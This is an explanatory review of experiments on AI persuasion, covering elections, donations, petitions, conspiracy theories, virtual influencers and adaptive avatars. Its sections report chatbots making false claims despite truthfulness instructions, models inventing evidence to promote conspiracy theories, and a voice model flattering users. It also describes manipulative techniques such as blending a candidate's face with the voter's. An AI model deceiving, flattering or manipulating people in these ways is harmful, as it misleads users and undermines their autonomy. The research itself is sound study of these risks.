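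### Elections in three countries

Voters' minds should be harder to change about candidates than about policies, since most voters have already heard a great deal about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as the journal's regional press office notes (Nature Asia, 2025).

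In the United States, the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements. A Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still votes for Trump, so the points don't measure the share of voters who changed their vote. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, found large effects on an issue that people had presumably thought about less.

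Here too, the chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. If they are right, two opposing campaigns could give the same chatbot the same instructions to be truthful, and it could still make more inaccurate claims for one than for the other.

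### AI against human persuaders

In early comparisons, AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09.

The results behind that average vary widely, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some studies asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to write a single message about vaccination or policy, while others put GPT-4 or Claude into a live debate. Some measured people's attitudes, and others only asked how effective a message seemed. Together, format, topic and AI model accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, and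 conversations did better than single messages. But the analysis had only 12 results to explain, and a statistical model with that many factors can fit almost anything, as the researchers warn. The average is mainly useful as a historical summary, because it covers work available by May 2025 and mixes systems several generations apart.

The human persuaders in these comparisons were often a weak benchmark too, since online volunteers have little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for successfully steering others' quiz answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better.

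*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a much harder contest, which researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In the main experiments, a computer matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten British policies. Participants weren't told which they had, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and all of them had the information instructions that had worked best in the earlier research.

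The researchers recruited skilled human opponents from three groups. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited about the top tenth. They hired canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues.

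| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation and rewards | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | About three hours of practice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
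| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, eight paid hours of research; the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

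Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. A special tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and AI still led by 4.1. (The same analysis puts AI's earlier lead at 6.0 rather than 4.6, because it compares each group only with the AI results from its own experiment.)

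Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it had understood them.

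AI seems to have won by giving people more to read, with more evidence in it, rather than through charm or cunning. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Liu and colleagues had proposed that AI's advantage came partly from expressing more conviction, but in this contest AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. The slowed-down version changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. No campaign would choose to slow its chatbot down, so the finding doesn't reduce AI's advantage in practice.

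In the contest, the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### From opinions to donations and signatures

Participants can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the researchers added an experiment with money, in which 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

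Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. It had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. The canvassers' job is to talk to people, so they may have been less persuasive when typing to strangers, and the request was for only £1. Still, AI was about three times as effective as canvassers raising money for their own cause.

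*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. A chatbot tried to persuade them to sign one of several real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

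The chatbots that changed opinions most were different from those that collected the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, and found no significant correlation between how much a chatbot changed support for a petition and how much it changed signing. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

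The likely explanation is that the conversations affected people differently. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters who had not got round to signing and didn't need more facts. Political campaigners call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation.

The missing correlation concerns types of chatbot, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been likelier to sign. Eight or fifteen conditions are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship, particularly as the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. But most of what researchers know about which techniques work, including that facts matter and personal data doesn't, comes from attitude scores. The petition results are a good reason not to assume that the same techniques will also sell products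 or turn out voters.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether the truth has an advantage than most political questions, where an honest advocate can find good arguments for either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false.

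There was no control chat, because earlier work with this method had found almost no change in people who discussed something else. The results are therefore changes in belief from before the conversation to after it. In the first study, the team removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when this version argued against the conspiracy theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and was about as effective. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%.

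The truth did have some advantage among the largest changes. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. But people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and its information as newer when it promoted a theory. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind.

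In the third study, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, 5.9% of the claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without it. Its persuasive effect when promoting the theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed, at 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no attempt to do so. It often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

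This seems to conflict with the British finding that fabrication added nothing to persuasion, but the subject matter probably explains the difference. A chatbot arguing for a tax policy can use plenty of true statements, so fabrication adds little, while one arguing that the moon landing was faked soon has to make something up. Even so, accuracy was not a complete defence, because a chatbot can mislead people by presenting true statements without their context. Checking each claim separately may not reveal this.

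In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models available in early 2026. They kept the models' normal safeguards in place but allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the participant's theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
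|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and people believed it less afterwards. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but three of the four had not. These models are no longer the newest, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but was at least as effective, which again suggests that a chatbot can mislead people without making false claims at a high rate.

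Participants in this study also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Talking to a chatbot that argued against the theory reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Talking to one that promoted the theory had much weaker effects. The increases for Claude and Grok were about 9 points and could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. For ethical reasons, nobody published their posts.

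### How long the effects last

Much of the change fades within weeks. A month after one of the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the election experiments reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third remained after more than a month.

The contest between AI and human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to AI or to a canvasser were no more generous than the control group when they received another £1 about four and a half months later.

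A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a 14-minute conversation that most people had probably forgotten. It also counts against the common suspicion that participants in these experiments only tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Someone who was just being polite in November would have little reason to still give a slightly different answer the following September.

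How long a false belief lasts is harder to study. Costello and colleagues could not ethically leave people misinformed, so they followed every misleading conversation with one in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the first study, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. An immediate and detailed correction can therefore undo the damage. Few people misled outside an experiment will receive one, and researchers do not know what happens to their beliefs over the following months.

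### What a paid conversation leaves out

Participants were online volunteers who were paid and had agreed to read and reply for several minutes, so they gave the conversation more attention than political messages usually get. They spent a median of 14 minutes on one policy, which is a long time compared with what someone scrolling through a phone would give it. In the experiments by Velez and colleagues, a single paid conversation about universal basic income moved opinions ten times as far as eight weeks of arguments slipped into ordinary chats.

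The researchers also chose the subject, or at least the kind of subject. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to shift, and Costello and colleagues asked for theories that people were unsure about. These choices are sensible for comparing techniques, but they favour large effects. The experiments also had no one arguing the other side. In an election, both campaigns could use the same models on the same voters, and some of the effects would presumably cancel out.

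Every persuader in these experiments was a stranger to the participant, so the results could overstate or understate persuasion in ordinary life. People may resist a stranger less because they have no history of disagreement, or they may trust a stranger less than a friend. Messages from friends can be unusually effective at getting people to vote, so AI outperformed unfamiliar debaters but might not outperform a voter's sister or doctor. A familiar chatbot might have the same advantage as a friend.

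Finally, everyone communicated by typing. This favours a system that can write 294 words in under a second, and it deprives a good canvasser of a voice and a face. The human experts might have done better in person, where listeners would tire of hearing 37 factual claims. However, earlier research on political messages found only a small advantage for video over text, so a face may not add much, whether it is a canvasser's or an avatar's.

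## Experiments with virtual influencers and adaptive avatars

Virtual influencers have a visible face, which the typed debates lacked, but most of them don't debate with people. An account such as Miquela's shows all its followers the same picture and caption. Marketing researchers therefore test virtual influencers much like advertisements, asking whether people trust the persona and would buy what it promotes. Psychologists separately began testing avatars that respond to their viewer about twenty years ago, in virtual-reality laboratories, and researchers have only recently connected such avatars to language models.

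### A mock post and a questionnaire

In the usual influencer experiment, researchers make up an Instagram post and produce several versions with the same product and caption but a different influencer. One participant might see a human and another a computer-generated woman. Participants spend a few minutes looking at the post, rating the influencer's trustworthiness, often on a seven-point scale, and saying how likely they would be to buy the product. Because a computer assigns the versions at random, this is a sound way to test how the picture affects first impressions.

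Saumer, Neureiter and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Presence, Real-Life Influence?*, applied the method to health advice. They showed 443 people in the UK, aged 16 to 26, three posts by "Ava", an invented influencer who described her insomnia and what she did about it. About a third saw photographs of a real woman, a third saw photographs edited to look computer-generated, and a third saw a cartoon. The researchers did not tell them which type of image they were seeing. Participants then answered questions about their parasocial bond with Ava, such as whether they felt emotionally connected to her, and about their plans to live more healthily to sleep better.

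On the seven-point scale, people's bond with Ava was 0.31 points weaker when she was near-human than when she was a real woman, and 0.59 points weaker when she was a cartoon. Their health intentions did not clearly differ between the three versions. Saumer and colleagues nevertheless argue that influencers persuade through this bond, because each extra point of bond went with intentions that were 0.28 points stronger. Through the bond alone, replacing the woman with the cartoon would weaken intentions by 0.59 × 0.28 = 0.17 points. But apart from the bond, the cartoon was estimated to strengthen intentions by 0.13 points, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The researchers also could not assign the bond at random, so its link with intentions may have another cause. People with sleep problems felt closer to Ava in all three versions, and someone who already wants to sleep better may both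 warm to her and plan to cut down on coffee.

Du and You (2026), in *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising*, used eye-tracking so as not to rely only on what people say. They showed 120 students in South Korea advertisements for an invented brand of vitamin C and recorded how long each student looked at the influencer's face, the product and the text. Virtual influencers tended to attract more looks, but human ones produced more favourable attitudes and stronger intentions to buy. Looking longer at the face was associated with better ratings of the advertisement only when the influencer was human. Perhaps some people stare at a virtual face to work out what is odd about it. If so, a company that judges its virtual influencer by the attention it attracts will overestimate how persuasive it is.

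Du and You acknowledge that their sample was too small to test that difference between faces properly. They also used only two human and two virtual influencers, whom they matched for attractiveness and familiarity by asking ten students. If one of the virtual influencers had an off-putting smile, the results would look the same as if people disliked virtual influencers in general. Pooling many experiments that use different faces reduces this risk somewhat.

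### What the pooled experiments show

*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) pooled 46 experiments. People liked virtual influencers and their messages less than human ones, but the two did not clearly differ in their effects on intentions or behaviour. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction* (Looi, Chu and Liu, 2025), covered 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found virtual influencers less persuasive overall, particularly in shaping perceptions and attitudes. In *A meta analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers*, which pooled 135 experiments, influencers did better than virtual influencers, celebrities and brands' own posts. *Is the Virtual Less Authentic?*, a review of 73 studies, concludes that human influencers are more credible in some circumstances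 and virtual ones in others.

Human influencers therefore have a fairly reliable advantage in how much people like them, and a less reliable one in sales. This is plausible because someone deciding whether to buy shampoo also considers their hair and the price, which are the same whoever promotes it.

Chu and colleagues found that virtual influencers did worse than human ones when the post showed a low follower count or none at all, but the difference was negligible when the count was high. A made-up persona such as Ava has no reputation, so experiments with unknown faces may understate how effective an established virtual influencer can be.

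*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026) combines 76 studies, with a total sample of 64,545, to measure how people's opinions about a virtual influencer are correlated. It excludes experiments that compare virtual influencers with humans. If one person rates a virtual influencer as one standard deviation more human-like than another person does, the first person's intention to buy is about 0.45 standard deviations higher on average. The statistical model attributes 0.25 standard deviations of this difference to human-likeness directly, and 0.20 to a chain in which human-likeness raises credibility, credibility raises engagement, and engagement improves attitudes.

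Those figures are much larger than the differences in most experiments, but they are weaker evidence of cause. The same people answered all the questions at about the same time, so anyone who liked the influencer could have given higher ratings on every question. Attitude and purchase intention correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 in the two groups of studies the researchers compared, which suggests that the two sets of questions measure nearly the same thing.

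*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* also concludes that follower numbers don't matter. This seems to contradict Chu and colleagues, but both could be right. Chu and colleagues tested whether fame narrows the gap between virtual and human influencers, whereas the other analysis tested whether, among virtual influencers, credibility and purchase intention are more closely related for small accounts than for big ones.

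### Why results on realism conflict

Making a virtual face more realistic changes several things at once, and some of them work against each other.

People usually trust virtual influencers more when they look realistic. In 29 experiments with 6,497 participants, Looi and colleagues found that human-like virtual influencers were generally more persuasive than ones that looked like anime characters. *Exploring the impact of visual realism on user engagement with virtual influencer* (2024) reports that more realistic virtual influencers also got more engagement on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and that fans' ratings of their warmth and competence partly explained the difference. A studio that can afford a realistic face can probably also afford better writers and more promotion, so the platform data can't separate the effect of the face from the effects of writing and promotion.

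*Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* (2025) reports two experiments in which people consistently found anime-like influencers more novel than human-like ones, while human-like influencers could gain engagement and purchase intent by seeming more trustworthy. Novelty may matter more to a brand that wants people to stop scrolling, and trust to one that wants them to believe a claim about vitamins. Novelty also wears off, so an experiment with a single post measures its effect at its strongest.

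Many researchers also invoke the "uncanny valley", which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that people like an artificial figure more as it becomes more human-like, but that liking dips just before full realism, when the figure is almost human and becomes unsettling. Saumer and colleagues cite this idea to explain their results, but the results don't show this dip. People felt closest to the real woman, less close to the near-human Ava and least close to the cartoon, whereas an uncanny valley would put the near-human Ava below the cartoon. A general preference for more human-looking figures would explain this order without a valley. The edited photographs of Ava may not have been unsettling, since people thought she looked only a little less real in them than in the unedited ones.

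The fit between influencer and product may matter too. In *Are human or virtual influencers more effective when advertising products*, Modarelli describes an experiment by Liu and Lee with 352 people. Participants found virtual influencers less authentic whatever they promoted, but this disadvantage was easier to limit with functional products than with products people buy for the experience or for what they symbolise. That seems sensible, because a virtual influencer can list a vacuum cleaner's features but can't describe a holiday from experience.

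Other research has not supported this pattern well. *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* ran 44 tests of whether product type, age, culture and other factors changed what drives purchase intention. A few results were initially significant, including two for product type, but none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### Labels for sponsorship and for being virtual

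An influencer's post can carry one label disclosing that a company paid for it and another disclosing that the person in it does not exist. Regulators increasingly require the second label.

*Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) tested disclosure labels in two experiments with 245 and 429 American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram. A prominent label made a virtual influencer seem less credible than either a human influencer or a virtual one with a subtle label. Lower credibility was associated with worse opinions of the brand and less intention to buy. A virtual influencer with a subtle label sometimes seemed less credible than the human and sometimes did not. The second experiment also varied whether the product was digital, on the theory that a virtual influencer suits a virtual product, but this made no difference.

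The result gives companies a reason to keep the label small. It also suggests that an unlabelled virtual influencer is credible partly because some viewers take her for a real woman, and to that extent her influence is closer to manipulation than to persuasion. The experiments can't show how much of the drop came from viewers learning that she isn't real, because a large label may also make any post look more like an advertisement.

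Sponsorship labels can remove the advantage of human-like virtual influencers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The next hype in social media advertising*, found that people thought messages from human-like influencers more credible than messages from anime-like ones, but only when the post did not disclose that it was sponsored. *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* found the same for engagement and purchase intent. When posts disclosed sponsorship, the anime-like influencers' novelty began to help them. These results fit the theory of persuasion knowledge, in which viewers who know that a post is an advertisement judge the advertisement rather than the influencer. A cartoon character may then persuade them as well as a human-like one.

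### Virtual sales streamers

In live-stream shopping, which is especially popular in China, a host demonstrates products on video and answers questions from viewers, who can buy without leaving the stream. A virtual streamer is an animated host. A person may control it through motion capture, or software may run it alone, in which case it can sell all night. Virtual streamers have a public following, like virtual influencers, and also reply to viewers, like adaptive avatars.

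*Unveiling the role of virtual streamer's interaction attributes* (Li, Cheng and He, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons of virtual and human hosts. One found that sensory language, such as describing how a food feels in the mouth, was associated with higher purchase intention when a human used it and lower intention when a virtual streamer did. Viewers presumably know that a virtual streamer hasn't tasted the food. Another found that AI hosts had some advantage in practical matters among people who came to buy, while human hosts did better in every respect among people who came to watch.

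In a third comparison, consumers were more tolerant of a brand when the host who said something inappropriate on air was virtual rather than human. This may reassure companies, but it is worrying for consumers, because a brand's fear of embarrassment helps restrain human salespeople.

Li and colleagues' own study was a survey of 479 people. Those who thought a virtual streamer's responses were intelligent and humanlike also reported being more absorbed in the stream, and more absorbed viewers reported a stronger parasocial relationship and more willingness to buy and donate. The survey can't establish whether good replies cause the attachment or whether attached viewers rate the replies more favourably. An experiment could test this by having the same animated host present the same products but answer well for some viewers and badly for others.

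### What one post cannot show

Saumer and colleagues measured a parasocial bond after people had seen only three posts by Ava, all about insomnia, so they can only have captured a first impression. The theory of parasocial relationships concerns familiarity that builds over time. A person who follows Miquela for a year might see hundreds of posts about her friends, clothes and opinions. That familiarity could make a virtual influencer much more persuasive than the experiments suggest, but it could also make her boring, since novelty seems to be part of her appeal.

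Followers also choose whom to follow, whereas experiments show virtual influencers to a cross-section of volunteers, many of whom would otherwise scroll past them. In Saumer and colleagues' sample, the average rating of computer-generated influencers as creepy, scary or suspicious was 5.1 out of 7. People who see virtual influencers outside experiments probably dislike them less than these volunteers did.

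Most of these studies could measure only whether participants said they would buy a product, because the researchers had invented it. Surveys of people who already know virtual influencers also rely on stated intentions. In *When parasocial relationships meet food technology neophobia*, Li and Chen (2026) asked 443 people about foods made from ingredients that would otherwise go to waste. Those who felt closer to a virtual influencer were more willing to buy such foods on her recommendation, though less so if they distrusted new food technology. Measuring the effect on purchases would require a trial in which people are assigned to follow an account for several months and researchers then check what they buy. Nobody appears to have published one. Field experiments, including one in advertising with 1.8 million consumers, can measure behaviour in ordinary use.

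Researchers have given even less attention to wellbeing. A teenager might find it easier to dismiss a perfect body if she knows an artist drew it, or she might absorb the standard anyway, as people do with retouched photographs. To find out which, researchers would need to measure body satisfaction before and after people see matched virtual and human influencers, ideally over weeks.

The nearest large source of evidence is audience comments. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) compared 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual performers and three human ones with audiences of similar size. Software classed 12.5% of the comments on the virtual performers as negative, compared with 6.7% for the humans. About 18% of comments on the virtual performers concerned their artificiality, which hardly came up for the humans. Negative comments were also more concentrated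 in discussions of mental health and body image.

This is not evidence that virtual influencers damage anyone's body image, because a negative comment, such as one calling a computer-generated waist ridiculous, may be a healthy reaction. With only three pairs, the differences could also come from the individuals compared. One pair, for example, matches Apoki, an animated pop star, with the girl group Young Posse.

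### Blending a candidate's face with the voter's

Unlike an influencer, an adaptive avatar can show each viewer a different face. Psychologists had worked out several ways to exploit this long before language models could write what the avatar says.

One way to adapt an avatar is to blend its face with the viewer's. Software marks matching points on two photographs, such as the corners of the eyes, and moves each point part of the way from one face to the other. Suppose a politician's eyes are 60 millimetres apart and a voter's are 70. In a blend that is 60% politician and 40% voter, the eyes are 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 64 millimetres apart. The software does this for every point and mixes the colours in the same proportions. The result still looks like the politician, and most viewers don't notice that it also looks a little like them.

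Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested whether American voters prefer candidates who look like them in three experiments published in 2008. In one, a week before the 2004 presidential election, they showed people pictures of George W. Bush and John Kerry, with the participant's face blended into one candidate's and a stranger's into the other's. Independents and weak partisans preferred the candidate who had some of their own features, but strong partisans were not swayed.

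In 2006, the researchers again found a strong preference for facially similar candidates, this time with two candidates for governor of Florida whom the participants did not know well. In the last experiment, participants also received information about the candidates' parties and policies. These mattered more than facial similarity, which helped only unfamiliar candidates.

If these results are right, they describe pure manipulation, because a voter cannot examine and reject her own facial features as she could an argument. However, the evidence is old, and no large preregistered replication seems to have followed. The method has since become easier to use. The researchers had to collect a photograph of each voter, but many people have now put photographs of themselves online or given them to an app.

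### Copied movements, constant gaze and matched voices

Avatars can also copy people. A virtual-reality headset records its wearer's head movements, so a program can make an avatar repeat them a few seconds later. In 2005 Bailenson and Nick Yee had a virtual character argue for a campus security rule to students wearing headsets. For some students the character repeated their head movements after four seconds, and for others it used movements recorded from someone else. The students who were copied found the character more persuasive and likeable than the others did, and few of them noticed the copying.

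That finding has not replicated reliably. In 2016, Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton of University College London reported two experiments on mimicry and rapport. In the first, which had 50 participants, people felt more rapport with avatars that copied them. The second, a preregistered experiment with 40 participants, found no effect on rapport or trust. These experiments measured liking and trust rather than agreement with an argument, and 40 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, designers of persuasive avatars cannot count on mimicry to work.

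In virtual reality, a speaker can appear to look at each of two listeners the whole time, because each listener's headset draws its own version of the room. In person, the speaker would have to divide their gaze between them. When Bailenson and colleagues tested this in 2005, women agreed more with the speaker's message under constant gaze, but men did not. An effect that appears in only one subgroup is often due to chance, so this one needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

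Designers can also match a synthetic voice to the listener's personality. In 2001 Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee put synthetic voices on a mock bookselling website. They made some sound extroverted, with louder, faster and more varied speech, and others introverted. People preferred the voice that matched their own personality and thought better of the book reviews it read out, even though they knew the voice came from a computer. Current software can clone a particular person's voice from a recording.

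### Spoken conversations with language models

Most early avatars recited a script, so experiments with them could not test whether a chatbot persuades people better when they can hear or see it. Connecting a language model to a voice or a face makes such a test possible, but few experiments have done this directly.

In the largest experiment with speech, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes and could interrupt it, as in a phone call. A control group only recorded their own views, and there was no text version of the conversation. Before and afterwards, all 616 participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far).

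When the researchers told the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, opinion moved 0.96 points towards that view. When they told it to hold the opposite view, opinion moved 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position and no instructions to persuade anyone, the model still moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

A shift of 0.96 on this scale is about 10 points out of 100, close to the average of 9.4 in the British text experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the subjects and instructions differed, but it suggests that conversations remain persuasive when they are spoken rather than typed, with no sign that speech greatly increases the effect.

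The transcripts help explain the lopsided result. When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it responded to the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued the opposite, it did so for only 25%, and it changed the subject and hedged more often. Its training may have inclined it toward the first position, or good arguments for the second may have been harder to find. Participants rated it about equally persuasive in both cases.

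Another language model coded the transcripts and identified flattery or avoidance of real disagreement in at least 87% of conversations in every group. This behavior had no detectable relationship with how far opinions moved, but people rated flattering conversations as more persuasive. Companies will therefore learn little about a voice assistant's influence by asking users whether it has influenced them.

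In a smaller study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models changed people's views more than a control conversation did, both in text and in speech. But only 24 people used speech, and they could read a transcript as they went along, so the study can't show which form is more persuasive.

### Avatars against text

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) made the most direct comparison between a talking avatar and a text chatbot. They assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups spoke with an animated-looking character that answered aloud: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot with no picture, and the sixth had no conversation. All the conversations were about sustainability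 and lasted at least five minutes.

Beforehand and afterwards, participants chose between two products in each of four pairs, such as two soaps at the same price, one with less packaging. They also rated their environmental attitudes on a seven-point scale. The table compares each group with participants who had no conversation, after adjusting for everyone's starting scores and backgrounds.

| Conversation partner | Extra low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Change in environmental attitudes (points out of 7) |
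|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | +0.61 | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Emma Watson likeness | +0.48 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 (could be chance) |

The comparison between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot is the most informative because both had the same neutral personality and facts, and closely matched instructions. Conversations with the woman led to an average of 0.40 more low-packaging choices per person than conversations with the chatbot, equivalent to two in five people switching one product. The difference in their effects on attitudes could be due to chance. None of the conversations made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share information about climate change.

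So a voice and a picture can affect choices, at least in a shopping exercise with no real purchases. It's less clear why, because the avatar added a face, a voice and spoken replies all at once. People also speak faster than they type, so five minutes of talking probably covered more than five minutes of typing. AI lost its lead over elite debaters when researchers made its replies slower and shorter, and the avatar's advantage might likewise come from how much was said.

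The text chatbot was also a weak comparison. It had no effect on product choice, whereas chatbots in the political experiments had large effects. The researchers had told it to mention a packaging comparison once and otherwise to give figures only if asked. This kept the groups comparable, but it removed the many facts that make text persuasive. A face might add much less to a chatbot that was trying as hard as it could to persuade.

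About two months later, half of the participants returned. Only the whale group still clearly made more low-packaging choices than the control group, by 0.66 out of four, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 1.10. Participants had been able to talk to their assigned character again in August, so this difference is not the lasting effect of a single conversation. The whale group also did not clearly make more of these choices than the other avatar groups. The researchers had written the whale as a victim describing damage to its home, and that story could explain the result as much as the choice of a whale does.

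Other comparisons have found less benefit from a visible face or body. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a virtual reality experiment in which giving an agent a body increased people's sense that someone was there, but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a large study in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people watched a video of a hospital avatar answering a patient's questions. The written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to their trust, and the avatar's hospital uniform contributed least.

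None of these avatars changed its face to suit the viewer, although the whale adapted what it said. *Future You* (2025) comes closer to a fully personal avatar. Its software ages a photograph of the user, clones the user's voice and has a language model speak as the user's older self, to strengthen the user's sense of connection with their future. The researchers compared text, voice and a lip-synced avatar, and the main effects were similar in all three, according to Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn.

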